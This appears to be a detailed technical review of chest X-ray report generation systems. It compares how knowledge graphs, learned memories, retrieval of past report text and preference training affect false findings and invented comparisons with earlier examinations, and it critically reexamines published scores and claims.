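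A comparison on IU X-ray avoids some of these problems because Jin and colleagues evaluated both DCL and PromptMRG themselves. DCL had a precision of 0.168 and a recall of 0.167, compared with 0.213 and 0.229 for PromptMRG. PromptMRG also scored higher on MIMIC-CXR, so its advantage is less likely to come only from differences in scoring. Both systems' precision on IU X-ray was less than half of their precision on MIMIC-CXR, so a system's precision on one collection is a poor guide to its precision on another.

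Tang and colleagues' system, GDMRG, adds a graph to a design like PromptMRG's. The graph's 18 nodes match PromptMRG's conditions, and its links are based on how often pairs of conditions occur together in the training data. To keep common conditions from dominating, the system divides each pair's count by the geometric mean of the two conditions' counts, and it keeps only the strongest tenth of the links. A graph network turns this graph into the classifier's weights, so the decision about one condition reflects what the classifier has learned about related ones.

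Tang and colleagues write that this slightly lowers recall on low-confidence predictions and reduces false positives. Raising the classifier's threshold would have the same effect without a graph. To show that the links themselves help, an experiment would have to show that the classifier produces fewer false positives with the graph than without it at the same recall.

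## Knowledge bases learned from reports during training

Even an automatically built graph depends on people's choices about which entities and relations to keep. A learned knowledge base avoids most of these choices. Training fills its rows, called slots, with whatever helps the system write reports, and nobody decides in advance that a particular slot should represent effusions.

Learning the knowledge base from reports saves labour and makes it easy to move a method to a new collection of reports. But a slot in the knowledge base can store anything that recurs in the training text, including medical facts, such as that effusions and collapsed lung tissue often occur together, and writing habits, such as the use of "unchanged".

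### The memories in R2Gen and R2GenCMN

Chen, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer*, started from the observation that similar images have reports with similar phrases, such as "the lungs are clear bilaterally". Their system, R2Gen, has a small memory of three slots, which it updates after every word. Attention first combines the old slots with the latest word into a candidate memory *C*. The new memory is then a mixture of the old one and the candidate:

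*M*ₜ = σ(*G*₁) ⊙ *M*ₜ₋₁ + σ(*G*₂) ⊙ tanh(*C*)

The system computes *G*₁ and *G*₂ from the old memory and the latest word. The function σ turns them into numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Old content stays where σ(*G*₁) is close to 1, and new content enters where σ(*G*₂) is close to 1. The memory then changes how the generator's layers scale and shift their values, which affects the word the generator chooses next.

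R2Gen's memory is a running summary of the report so far, so it is different for every report. Only the weights that update and read it carry over from training. The image does not feed directly into this memory. After "there is no relevant", the memory can make "change" more likely as the next word, but it holds no evidence about whether anything changed.

The memory in R2GenCMN lasts longer. It has 2,048 vectors that stay the same for every patient once training ends (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Cross-modal Memory Networks for Radiology Report Generation*). For each image region, the system finds the 32 stored vectors that match it best and combines them by ordinary attention into a single response. The words of the report query the same stored vectors, so the word "lung" and the region that shows the lungs can select the same ones. In the paper's equations, the responses for the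 image regions replace the original image vectors, so the generator receives information about the patient only as mixtures of stored vectors.

Both papers report label scores on MIMIC-CXR with and without the memory. The last column gives the same kind of rough estimate as for the graph systems.

| Version | BLEU-4 | Precision | Recall | False findings per 100 reference findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
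| Base generator | 0.090 | 0.331 | 0.224 | 45 |
| R2Gen's memory, attached only to the output | 0.095 | 0.325 | 0.243 | 50 |
| Full R2Gen | 0.103 | 0.333 | 0.273 | 55 |
| Separate memories for image and text | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.255 | 54 |
| R2GenCMN, one shared memory | 0.106 | 0.334 | 0.275 | 55 |

Both memories raised recall by about 0.05 and left precision almost unchanged. The generators mentioned more of the true findings, but about two thirds of the findings they claimed were still false, so the number of false findings probably rose by about a fifth. R2Gen's reports were also longer than the base generator's and closer in length to the radiologists' reports, which is consistent with R2Gen making more claims.

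The memory did not solve the problem of rare findings either. Consolidation accounts for 3.9% of R2Gen's training set and 6.3% of the reference findings in the test set, but R2Gen reported it in only 2.9%. Chen, Song and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance and describe the generator's behaviour as a kind of majority voting.

### How M2KT fills its knowledge base

*Radiology Report Generation with a Learned Knowledge Base and Multi-modal Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that later papers often call M2KT. M2KT builds its memory from whole reports written by radiologists and keeps the result, whereas R2Gen's memory takes in the words of one report as the generator writes it.

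The memory is a matrix *M* with up to 60 slots of 512 numbers each. At the start, the diagonal entries are 1 and all others are 0, so the first slot is (1, 0, 0, …), the second is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. The slots must start out different because identical slots would produce the same queries, receive the same updates and stay identical throughout training.

At each training step, a report encoder turns the radiologist's report into a matrix *T* with one vector per token. The slots then act as queries, and the tokens supply the keys and values:

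Δ*M*ₜ = attention(*M*ₜ₋₁, *T*)

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + norm(Δ*M*ₜ)

Each slot takes in a weighted average of the tokens that match it best, and "norm" rescales this average before the system adds it to the slot. If a slot already resembles the vectors for "effusion" and "pleural", it tends to collect more from sentences about fluid. Unlike R2Gen's update, this one has no gate that can remove old content. It also doesn't depend on the image, so a sentence enters the memory the same way whether or not the X-ray supports it.

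For the lookup, M2KT averages the image vectors over all regions into a single vector *z* and uses it as the query:

*S* = attention(*z*, *M*ₜ)

The generator receives the result *S*, a single vector of "supporting knowledge", alongside the image vectors. Averaging the image regions into one query makes the lookup rather coarse. If an encoder divides the image into 49 regions and a small effusion fills one of them, that region contributes only about 2% of the query. Yang and colleagues freeze the memory after training, and the model reads from it for each new patient's image.

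The equations contain a mismatch between training and use. During training, the lookup uses *M*ₜ, which has just been updated with the report the generator is learning to write. The generator can therefore get hints about that report, which it won't have for a new patient. Yang and colleagues criticise an older system, TieNet, for a similar dependence on the reference report. The hints may weaken once the memory holds many reports, but they don't test this.

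### The two alignment losses

Most sentences in the reports are normal, so a memory filled this way could end up storing mainly normal phrases. Yang and colleagues add two training losses that are meant to direct it towards abnormalities. The first compares a patient's image vector *v* and report vector *t* with the vectors *v′* and *t′* of another patient:

loss = max(0, μ + d(*v*, *t*) − d(*v*, *v′*)) + max(0, μ + d(*t*, *v*) − d(*t*, *t′*))

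The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity. The loss is zero when the image is closer to its own report than to the other patient's image, and the report is closer to its own image than to the other patient's report, both by at least the margin μ. The margin is zero if the two patients have the same 14 CheXpert labels. Otherwise it is the larger of 0.5 and the share of labels that differ. The margin exceeds 0.5 only when at least eight labels differ, so the loss usually treats a patient who differs by one disease the same as a patient who differs by several.

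The other loss trains the average image vector to predict the 14 labels directly. Both losses train the image encoder, which supplies the query for the lookup, and the first also trains the report encoder, which supplies the memory's content. Neither loss acts on the slots. If both encoders learn to separate diseases, the memory is more likely to store information about them. Each alignment loss has a tenth of the weight of the word-prediction loss.

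### What the scores show about M2KT's memory

On MIMIC-CXR, M2KT had a label precision of 0.420 and a recall of 0.339, compared with 0.333 and 0.273 for R2Gen. At these rates, M2KT produced roughly 47 false findings per 100 reference findings and R2Gen produced 55, so M2KT seems to have made fewer false claims while finding more of the true ones.

However, this compares two whole systems, and M2KT has an advantage unrelated to its memory. Unlike R2Gen, it has a label loss that trains it on the 14 categories using labels from CheXpert, the program that also scores the finished reports.

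The scores also come from different groups, whose results for older systems disagree. TopDown, an image-captioning system, had a precision of 0.320 when R2Gen's designers ran its code and 0.166 when Yang and colleagues did. This difference of 0.154 for the same system makes M2KT's lead of 0.087 over R2Gen harder to interpret, although the lower figure doesn't suggest that the M2KT experiments inflated scores in general.

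*Knowledge Matters*, a system from the same group based on RadGraph triples, had higher label precision and slightly higher recall than the system with the learned memory. The systems differ in other ways too, but the learned memory was meant to make extracted triples unnecessary, and it did not outperform them.

The ablation that varies the number of slots gives only word-overlap scores:

| Slots | BLEU-4, MIMIC-CXR | BLEU-4, IU X-ray | CIDEr, IU X-ray |
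|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.149 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.154 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.375 |
| 30 | 0.107 | 0.174 | 0.407 |
| 60 | 0.111 | 0.173 | 0.416 |

M2KT's BLEU-4 on MIMIC-CXR rises steadily from 0.091 without a memory to 0.111 with 60 slots. This gain is larger than most of the fixed graphs achieved, and the steady rise makes chance a less likely explanation. But the paper gives no label precision for the version without a memory, so it doesn't show that the memory reduced false findings. The memory could have helped M2KT find more diseases or reproduce the radiologists' standard phrases.

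The row with one slot is a useful control because a single slot always gets an attention weight of 1, so the generator receives the same vector for every patient. That vector can't carry information about the individual X-ray, but on IU X-ray it still raised BLEU-4 by 0.005 and CIDEr by 0.020. Some of the gain with more slots may therefore come from the extra trainable parts or from variation between training runs.

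The number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) mattered as much as the number of slots. With one head instead of eight, BLEU-4 was 0.090 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.149 on IU X-ray, no better than the model without a memory. Yang and colleagues don't report whether the extra heads changed what the slots contain.

### "Unchanged" from a single examination

M2KT receives only the current examination, but the paper's two sample reports contain many comparisons with earlier ones. For one patient, the radiologist reports increasing effusions on both sides. M2KT correctly mentions the effusions but calls them "unchanged". A physician who relied on that word could miss that the patient was getting worse.

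Both of M2KT's reports begin with "there is no relevant change" and continue with "the monitoring and support devices are in constant position". Yang and colleagues present the sentence about devices as a success because it agrees with the radiologists' reports. The devices had not moved in either case, but M2KT had no earlier X-ray for comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that the knowledge base learned a template for describing support devices, which is plausible and would explain why both reports contain the same sentence.

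The memory isn't the only possible source of comparative phrases, since the basic model in the same comparison also writes "there is no relevant change" for one of the patients. M2KT's two reports contain 11 such phrases and the basic model's contain four, but M2KT's reports mention more findings, and two selected examples can't establish a rate. In an example from Ramesh and colleagues, R2Gen also describes the outlines of the heart and the central chest as "stable" without an earlier image.

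A learned memory could store phrases that compare an image with an earlier one, because most MIMIC-CXR reports contain comparison words and M2KT's update adds something from every report. The update does not separate statements about anatomy from statements that made sense only because the radiologist had two images.

### Removing comparisons from the training reports

The most direct remedy is to remove the comparisons from the text before training. Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for their system, CXR-ReDonE. One used a classifier to flag sentences with comparisons and the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them. The other used GILBERT, a smaller language model that marks each word to keep or remove. They trained and tested both on 103 reports that they had edited by hand. GILBERT matched the manual edits more closely, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.56, and was cheaper to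 run.

GILBERT reduced the number of comparison words across the whole collection from 259,376 to 82,074, a fall of 68%. "Worse" almost disappeared, but more than 40% of the instances of "unchanged" remained. Deleting words also left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", because the original sentence described the contours only as unchanged.

CXR-ReDonE retrieves stored text to write its reports, so cleaning that text changes the sentences it can copy. On test reports from which medical annotators had removed the comparisons, its best BERTScore, which measures similarity by comparing the meanings of words in context, rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. This is a relative improvement of 2.57%, though the abstract calls it absolute. Text without comparisons would match these edited references slightly better even if the medical findings were no more accurate.

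Ramesh and colleagues conclude that CXR-ReDonE invents significantly fewer comparisons. This is very likely, because it has fewer to copy, but they counted comparison words only in the training reports, not in the generated reports. Quigley and colleagues provide stronger evidence for cleaning, because they counted comparisons in generated reports and found that nearly all of them disappeared.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result from cleaned text. They used GPT-4 to edit 19,806 reports and continued training an existing generator on them. Lines containing a comparison word fell only from 1.34 to 1.28 per generated report. They conclude that better data alone can't prevent invented comparisons.

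The paper's figures suggest another explanation. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons, and 23,169 lines with a comparison word remained in the training set, or 1.17 per report. The generator's rate of 1.28 is close to that, so it may have learned the frequency from its training data. The experiment shows that partly cleaning reports with unusually many comparisons doesn't work, but it didn't test thorough cleaning.

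### Training a generator to prefer reports without comparisons

Banerjee and colleagues had more success with direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator on pairs of reports for the same image. The preferred report *y*₊ is GPT-4's edited version and the other, *y*₋, is the radiologist's original:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))])

π is the probability the generator assigns to a report, π₀ is that probability before this training began, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the edited version becomes more likely relative to the original. Because the versions differ mainly in their comparisons, the training signal comes mostly from them, and the comparisons that GPT-4 missed largely cancel out. The researchers also tried giving half or no weight to lines without a comparison.

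An automatic word search covered 1,383 examinations. A radiologist or a trainee, who didn't know which version had written each report, also reviewed 33 of them:

| Training | Comparison lines per report, word search | Comparison lines per report, experts | Reports with a major error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1.34 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Further training on edited reports | 1.28 | 0.97 | 61% |
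| Preference training, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.52 | 64% |
| Preference training, half weight on other lines | 0.28 | 0.30 | 85% |
| Preference training, other lines ignored | 0.39 | 0.39 | 70% |

This is good evidence that invented comparisons became rarer, because it counts them in the output and the experts' counts also fell. The version with the fewest comparisons also had the most major errors, in about 28 of 33 reports compared with 21. That difference is uncertain with so few reports, but this version also had a significantly lower automatic score for shared findings. The version with equal weights looks like the better compromise, since it roughly halved the experts' count without adding major errors.

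### Supplying the missing context

Removing every comparison from the training reports has a drawback, because radiologists compare images for good reason. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a generator trained only on cleaned reports can't describe real changes even when it has an earlier X-ray.

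Kang and colleagues avoided this by supplying the missing information. They trained one version of the model MedGemma-4B on single images and another with additional views, the reason for the examination, the imaging technique and up to two earlier examinations, where these existed. They then tested both versions without this context, so neither had an earlier examination for comparison, and searched the generated reports for 33 words and phrases such as "new" and "stable".

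The share of reports with such a word fell from 22.9% to 10.7% in the findings (611 to 285 of 2,668 reports) and from 43.8% to 25.8% in the impressions (1,734 to 1,021 of 3,955). This is probably because the version trained with context could learn when comparisons are appropriate. During its training, "new from prior exam" usually came with an earlier examination in the input.

The fall came with little loss of accuracy. In the same test without context, the version trained with context had an F1 of 40.6 for findings on the main test set, against 40.2 for the other version. For impressions, the scores were 51.6 and 52.7. The word search is imperfect because "increased" can describe the present image, and Banerjee and colleagues found that their similar search overcounted slightly. But this should affect both versions and is unlikely to explain a fall of half. Training with context reduced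 the problem, but a quarter of the impressions still contained a comparison word.

Li and colleagues' own method adjusts the generator's internal vectors as it produces a report. They take pairs of reports that differ only in whether they mention the patient's history, and measure how the vectors differ between them. From these differences they compute a direction that represents comparison language, then shift the vectors along it at each step to suppress that language. The method requires no retraining, and a hospital could turn it off when an earlier X-ray is available.

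On MIMIC-CXR impressions, a classifier's estimate of invented comparisons fell by only a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189, and the label F1 rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The estimate is not a direct count of invented comparisons. The method also worked less well on LLaVA-Med, which processes images differently, so a hospital would have to test it on its own generator.

### Reading and correcting a slot

Someone who finds a wrong triple in a graph, such as one that locates an effusion in the liver, can delete it, but a learned memory has no equivalent entry. Chen and colleagues note that the slots in R2Gen's memory matrix don't correspond one to one with patterns, and that the matrix works only as a whole. The matrix's content also changes with every word, so correcting it would mean changing the weights that produce it.

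R2GenCMN's fixed vectors are easier to study. Chen and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions for one patient and found that the word "lung" and the lung region of the image selected similar vectors, as did the word "hemidiaphragms" and its matching regions. This suggests that the memory connects words with anatomy, but it doesn't show what a vector contributes to a sentence or whether it encourages false findings.

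M2KT's 60 slots contain about 30,000 numbers, few enough to test systematically. A researcher could list the images for which each slot gets the most weight, then remove the slot and see which sentences change. The M2KT paper doesn't do this, and the result could be hard to interpret. Attention weights always add up to one, so if a slot with a weight of 0.4 is removed, another with a weight of 0.3 rises to 0.5. The generator's other parameters can also store a phrase like "no relevant change", as the basic model shows, so removing a slot that stores it might have little effect.

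Newer systems make the slots easier to identify by tying them to diseases. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, contrasts R2GenCMN's unlabelled slots with those of XPRONET, which groups image and text vectors under disease labels before training the generator. Dia-LLaMA, a system for chest CT, learns a "normal" and an "abnormal" vector for each disease. It checks which one the scan resembles more and adds the result to the language model's instructions. A physician could read those instructions and notice a wrong diagnosis before the report is written, but could not read the vectors.

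The idea also suits structured reporting, in which a system chooses from fixed answers instead of writing sentences, as in *Prototype-Based Knowledge Guidance for Fine-Grained Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026). In one such design covered by the survey, an external bank stores a vector computed from images for each possible answer, and the system uses the matching vectors to correct its answer scores. Someone could in principle recompute a misleading vector from better images without changing the others.

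In *Memory-based Cross-modal Semantic Alignment Network for Radiology Report Generation*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a trained memory bank and additional learned vectors that track the state of the report. Other systems fill the memory with encoded examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, AM-MRG, in *Activating Associative Disease-Aware Vision Token Memory for LLM-Based X-ray Report Generation*. It has one bank of image regions and one of report sentences. A classifier selects the regions that contributed most to its disease predictions, and a language model trained on clinical text encodes the sentences.

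AM-MRG looks up these banks with a Hopfield network, which starts from a disease-related query *f* and adjusts it to a new vector *f*\* that minimises

*E* = |*f*\* − *f*|² − β log Σⱼ exp(*f*\*·*mⱼ*/√*d*)

The first term keeps *f*\* close to the query, and the second pulls it towards the stored vectors *mⱼ* it resembles. The output is usually a blend of many examples, and the classifier can also store a region that it wrongly associated with a disease. But each sentence vector comes from one sentence in one report. If the designers record which one, they can trace a suspicious vector to its source and remove it, which isn't possible with a slot that mixes information from every report.

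Being able to trace a memory's content to its source matters because accuracy scores provide little information about the memory itself. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a review of systems for three-dimensional scans, finds that evaluations rarely separate a memory's effect from that of the image encoder or the rest of the system. It concludes that a memory is useful only when the person checking the output can see where its content came from and how it changes.

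## Retrieving stored sentences and past reports

Retrieval systems store readable text, so a misleading entry is easier to find and delete than one in a learned memory. Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2026) argue in *Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval* that invented findings are also less likely because radiologists wrote the text. Using radiologists' sentences probably does prevent garbled or anatomically impossible ones, but a sentence written about another patient may not fit the current one. If a system supplies five sentences and each independently has an 80% chance of fitting, all five fit only about a third of the time.

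### Sentences chosen by image and patient history

KERM, which Zhao and colleagues published in January 2026, stores 100,000 sentences that they call "facts". They took these sentences from the training reports of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and removed the duplicates, so most of them probably describe individual patients rather than disease in general.

KERM first uses MedCLIP, a pretrained image-text model, to find the ten sentences whose vectors are most similar to the X-ray's. It then makes a vector from the patient's clinical history and the reason for the examination, and keeps the five of those sentences whose vectors are closest to it. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B writes the report from the image and these five sentences.

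The comparison with the patient's history favours sentences on the same topic as that history. If a physician ordered the X-ray for suspected pneumonia, sentences about pneumonia will score well whether or not the X-ray shows it. The selection also does not explicitly check whether a sentence asserts pneumonia or rules it out.

During training, KERM also writes sample reports and receives a reward for each. The disease-level reward is the label F1 over the 14 CheXpert categories. For the sentence-level reward, GPT-3.5 compares the generated text with the radiologist's and gives a score from 0 to 1 for "consistency in meaning and writing style". KERM combines the two as

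reward = 0.6 × disease-level reward + 0.4 × sentence-level reward

Training is meant to make the words of high-scoring reports more likely. (The loss in the paper lacks a minus sign and would do the opposite, which is presumably a misprint.)

Neither reward specifically penalises false findings. Guessing can raise the disease-level reward, which uses F1. At KERM's final F1 of 0.415, a finding needs only about a 21% chance of being right to increase the expected reward. The sentence-level reward includes style, so copying the radiologist's "unchanged" would probably raise that reward.

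The ablation on MIMIC-CXR gives label precision and recall. The last column uses the same rough estimate as for the graph systems.

| Version | Precision | Recall | False findings per 100 reference findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.296 | 0.163 | 39 |
| Both rewards, no retrieval | 0.322 | 0.253 | 53 |
| Retrieval and sentence-level reward | 0.359 | 0.280 | 50 |
| Retrieval and disease-level reward | 0.363 | 0.282 | 49 |
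| Full KERM | 0.394 | 0.436 | 67 |

Retrieval alone raised BLEU-1 from 0.337 to 0.361, while the rewards alone gave 0.352. Comparing full KERM with the version that has both rewards but no retrieval better shows what retrieval contributes. In that comparison, retrieval raised precision by 0.072 and recall by 0.183, so the generator found more diseases and a larger share of its claims were right.

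However, the number of false findings probably rose, because the reports made many more claims. The estimate for the base model is especially uncertain, since its published F1 of 0.153 doesn't match its precision and recall. But the comparison with the rewards-only version doesn't depend on the base model's scores, and it also shows an increase, from 53 to 67. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the same scores that KERM "predicts much fewer false positive and false negative diseases". The scores support this for false negatives but not for false positives.

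KERM's precision is also lower than the 0.458 of *Knowledge Matters*, the graph system from 2021. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and point to KERM's higher F1. They state that KERM reduces hallucinations but don't count them, and they leave better ways of assessing them to future work.

The main example in the KERM paper is a patient with a pacemaker, for whom the base model wrongly reported an enlarged heart. KERM correctly describes the heart as normal, but its report still contains the word "unchanged", although KERM has no earlier X-ray for comparison.

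### Whole reports chosen by their findings

Two X-rays can look alike because the patients have a similar build or stood in a similar position. A retriever therefore has to learn which similarities matter medically. Training it to match each image only with its own report works poorly for this, because other patients' reports can describe the same findings.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, use RadGraph to choose better pairs. Their system, FactMM-RAG, compares training reports by RadGraph F1. For two reports with sets *q* and *d* of entities and relations, this is

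*s*(*q*, *d*) = 2|*q* ∩ *d*| / (|*q*| + |*d*|)

If one report has 20 items, the other has 30 and they share 15, the similarity is (2 × 15)/(20 + 30), or 0.6. For each report, the system keeps the two most similar reports that have the same diagnostic label and a similarity above a threshold. It then trains an encoder to place a patient's image close to the images and reports of these matching patients.

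The encoder turns the new X-ray into a vector, and the system retrieves the one past report with the closest vector. This search does not use RadGraph directly, because a new patient has no report yet. The system then gives the retrieved report and the X-ray to a version of LLaVA trained to use such reports.

The table gives results for 1,624 test examinations from MIMIC-CXR. Label F1 here covers only five common findings. Med-MARVEL is a retriever with the same type of encoder, but it was trained only on each patient's own image and report.

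| Method | Label F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without retrieval | 0.496 | 0.234 |
| Med-MARVEL's retrieved report, copied as it is | 0.550 | 0.212 |
| Generator with Med-MARVEL | 0.537 | 0.237 |
| FactMM-RAG's retrieved report, copied as it is | 0.605 | 0.249 |
| Generator with FactMM-RAG | 0.602 | 0.257 |

When the training pairs were chosen with RadGraph, label F1 was 0.065 higher than with Med-MARVEL and 0.106 higher than without retrieval. A poor retriever can make results worse. GLoRIA, another retriever that Sun and colleagues tested, lowered label F1 to 0.476.

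Copying the retrieved report was as accurate as generating a new one, at least on the five labels. The generator also had the X-ray and could have removed findings that didn't match the image, but either it rarely did so or it introduced about as many errors as it corrected. The gain in label accuracy therefore seems to come from the retriever, and the generator mainly improved the details that RadGraph F1 measures.

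Sun and colleagues also tested how good retrieval could get. For each test patient, they used the radiologist's own report to find the most similar report in the training set, which a real system couldn't do. Copying these reports gave an almost perfect label F1 of 0.992 but a RadGraph F1 of only 0.429. Some of the mismatch is due to wording, but the score suggests that even the best available past report contains many details that don't apply to the test patient. Giving these reports to the generator raised RadGraph F1 to 0.523, so the generator corrected some of the details, but far from all.

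Sun and colleagues did not report false findings separately or have physicians review the reports. They acknowledge that evaluation should ideally involve experts.

### Short phrases without comparisons

A past report that correctly mentions an effusion may also mention a pacemaker that the current patient doesn't have, and the generator receives both. Retrieving single sentences only partly solves this, because radiologists often put several findings in one sentence. *RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the reports into key phrases, each containing as little as possible beyond one finding.

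RadGraph first extracts the entities and relations from each report. The language model Llama 3.1 70B then receives the report and RadGraph's output and writes a list of phrases, following an instruction to leave out comparisons such as "improved" or "unchanged". The system uses both because RadGraph alone sometimes produces fragments, and a general language model alone may miss clinical details. The final store contains 243,064 different phrases, and each training image has about seven.

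The retriever has 50 learned query vectors that attend to the image. Each produces a predicted phrase vector and a probability *p* that the report should include such a phrase. During training, an algorithm pairs the predictions with the radiologist's phrases one to one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing phrase *i* with prediction *j* is

cost = −0.5*pⱼ* − sim(*tᵢ*, *rⱼ*)

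where *tᵢ* is the phrase's text vector, *rⱼ* is the predicted vector and sim is their cosine similarity. Training then moves the paired vectors closer together, raises the probabilities of the paired predictions and lowers the others. For a new X-ray, the system keeps the predictions with a probability above 0.4 and finds the nearest stored phrase for each.

The number of phrases therefore depends on the image, whereas KERM always supplies five sentences. GPT-4o turns the phrases into a report without access to the X-ray, so it can't correct a phrase that doesn't fit the patient. But if it follows its instructions, readers can trace every finding in the report to a retrieved phrase.

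On MIMIC-CXR, RA-RRG had a label F1 of 0.585, pooled over all findings, compared with 0.581 for the next best system, a vision-language model called M4CXR. RA-RRG had the lowest BLEU-4 of the systems compared, at 0.080. Training RA-RRG took 18 GPU hours, and Park and colleagues say comparable vision-language models need more than 200.

Park and colleagues measure two kinds of hallucination. They count comparison words in the generated reports, as Ramesh and colleagues did in the training text, and use RadGraph precision and recall to assess invented findings. They conclude that RA-RRG suppresses both. Fewer comparisons are to be expected, because the store contains few if any for the system to retrieve. Invented findings are harder to prevent by editing the store, because editing can't determine which phrases are true of the next patient.

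### Sentences for one part of the chest

Another way to avoid irrelevant text is to search with part of the image. In *AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a detector draws boxes around eight kinds of abnormality. The system turns the contents of each box into a vector and retrieves the three most similar stored phrases for the same abnormality. A phrase about an effusion therefore has to match the place where the detector found one. If the store has too few phrases for that abnormality, the system searches the phrases for all abnormalities and could return one about a different disease. A separate search supplies one complete past report as a template.

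This approach depends on the boxes being right. Only 790 training images had boxes drawn by experts, so the detector also learned from its own predictions on 112,425 other images. To remove implausible predictions, the system checks where each box lies:

overlap = area of the box inside an allowed region / area of the box

The check discards a box unless it overlaps an allowed region by more than 0.7. The allowed region is the outline of the heart for an enlarged heart, and the lower corners of the lungs for an effusion. On its own, the check raised the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of box accuracy, from 18.0% to 21.9%. This is still low, so many phrases probably start from a wrong or badly placed box.

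The ablation on MIMIC-CXR adds the components one at a time:

| Components | Label F1 | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected abnormalities only | 0.543 | 0.139 | 0.036 |
| + template report | 0.548 | 0.145 | 0.040 |
| + phrases for each box | 0.526 | 0.221 | 0.078 |
| + findings common in similar patients | 0.582 | 0.226 | 0.074 |
| Full AR-RRG, with image features and fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.352 | 0.152 |

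The retrieved phrases brought the reports closer to the radiologists' in detail and wording but lowered label F1 by 0.022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that retrieved text can introduce a style that reduces clinical consistency. The largest gains in RadGraph F1 and BLEU-4 came from giving the language model image features and fine-tuning it on radiology reports, rather than from retrieval. Zhang and colleagues still describe the retrieval as eliminating hallucinations, but they report no hallucination rate. They fine-tuned the model only on abnormal examinations, although the test set also contains normal ones. This could encourage the model to report disease in healthy patients.

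Zhang and colleagues, unusually, counted the errors introduced by the step that adds findings common in similar patients. The system finds the ten training images most similar to the new one. If more than six of those patients have a finding, it adds that finding to the list, even if the detector didn't flag it. With this step, the reports contained 1,087 more true findings and 625 more false ones, or about one extra false finding for every five or six reports. The added findings were right 63% of the time overall, 69% for effusions and only 25% for consolidation. Label F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.582 despite the extra false findings, because most of the additions were correct.

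The same step added support devices correctly 294 times and wrongly 167 times. In one of the paper's examples, an intensive care patient has a breathing tube, a feeding tube and a central line, none of which belongs to the detector's eight categories. The system inferred from similar patients that devices were present, and its report correctly states that the three devices "are visualized", although this was partly a guess.

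The example also shows how retrieved text can bring in a comparison. The version that uses only the detector describes an opacity in the right upper lung. Once the retrieved text is added, the report calls the opacity "persistent", although the system has only one X-ray. The radiologist had an earlier scan and wrote "stable".

Sloan and colleagues' system, STAR3, divides the chest into 29 regions and predicts which ones the report should mention and whether each is normal or abnormal. For each of these regions, it retrieves one sentence from a store of normal or abnormal sentences, then joins the sentences into a report without using a generator. It also uses the patient's earlier X-ray and the reason for the examination when these are available.

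Its training includes a useful exercise for preventing false findings. For a region's correct sentence, the system looks for a very similar sentence with one finding reversed, such as an effusion that is present instead of absent. It then applies the loss

loss = max(0, γ − (*s*₊ − *s*₋))

where *s*₊ is the image's similarity to the correct sentence, *s*₋ is its similarity to the reversed one, and γ is the required margin. The loss is zero only when the correct sentence wins by at least γ. This gives the retriever a direct reason to distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion", even though the sentences share most of their words.

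Radiologists wrote every sentence in STAR3's store, but in a test of single regions, the first sentence it retrieved matched the labels of the radiologist's description only 74.6% of the time. Sloan and colleagues report a label F1 of 0.713 but don't count false findings.

They point out that retrieval systems often return comparisons when there is no earlier examination. STAR3's final filter could add to this problem because, when several retrieved sentences describe the same finding, it favors those with words such as "stable" or "improved". This preference makes sense when the system has an earlier X-ray, but it still applies when there is none and STAR3 uses a learned placeholder vector.

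### Using the image to filter past reports

RG-MVR, which Fan and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to reduce the influence of past reports that resemble the image but describe the wrong findings. It follows PromptMRG in giving the generator predicted disease labels before it writes the report. It has three modules, for retrieval, fusion and disease prompts.

The retrieval module starts with a set of past reports from the MIMIC-CXR training data, each encoded as a vector. Attention over the whole set produces a general summary *m*. The module also selects the few reports most similar to the image and combines them:

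*r* = Σᵢ *wᵢuᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the vector of report *i*'s content, and *wᵢ* is an attention weight that rises with the report's similarity to the image. A gate then compares the result *r* with the image vector *v*:

*g* = σ(*W*[*v*; *r*])

*e* = *g* ⊙ *r* + (1 − *g*) ⊙ *v*

The gate *g* contains a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vectors. If the retrieved value is 0.8, the image's value is 0.2 and the gate is 0.25, the output is 0.35, much closer to the image's value. The gate is meant to move toward 0 when the image doesn't support the retrieved content.

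However, the training data has no labels for which retrieved reports are right. The gate learns from the same losses as the rest of the system, one for the words of the report and one for its disease labels, so it could learn to let through a retrieved phrase that radiologists often use, whether or not the image supports it. The summary *m* also reaches the next module without passing through this gate.

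The fusion module combines the image, the summary and the filtered reports as

*f* = α₁*v* + α₂*m* + α₃*e*

It computes the weights for each patient, and they add up to one. In principle, a clear abnormality on the image could get a large α₁. Fan and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the weights reflect how accurate the retrieved reports are.

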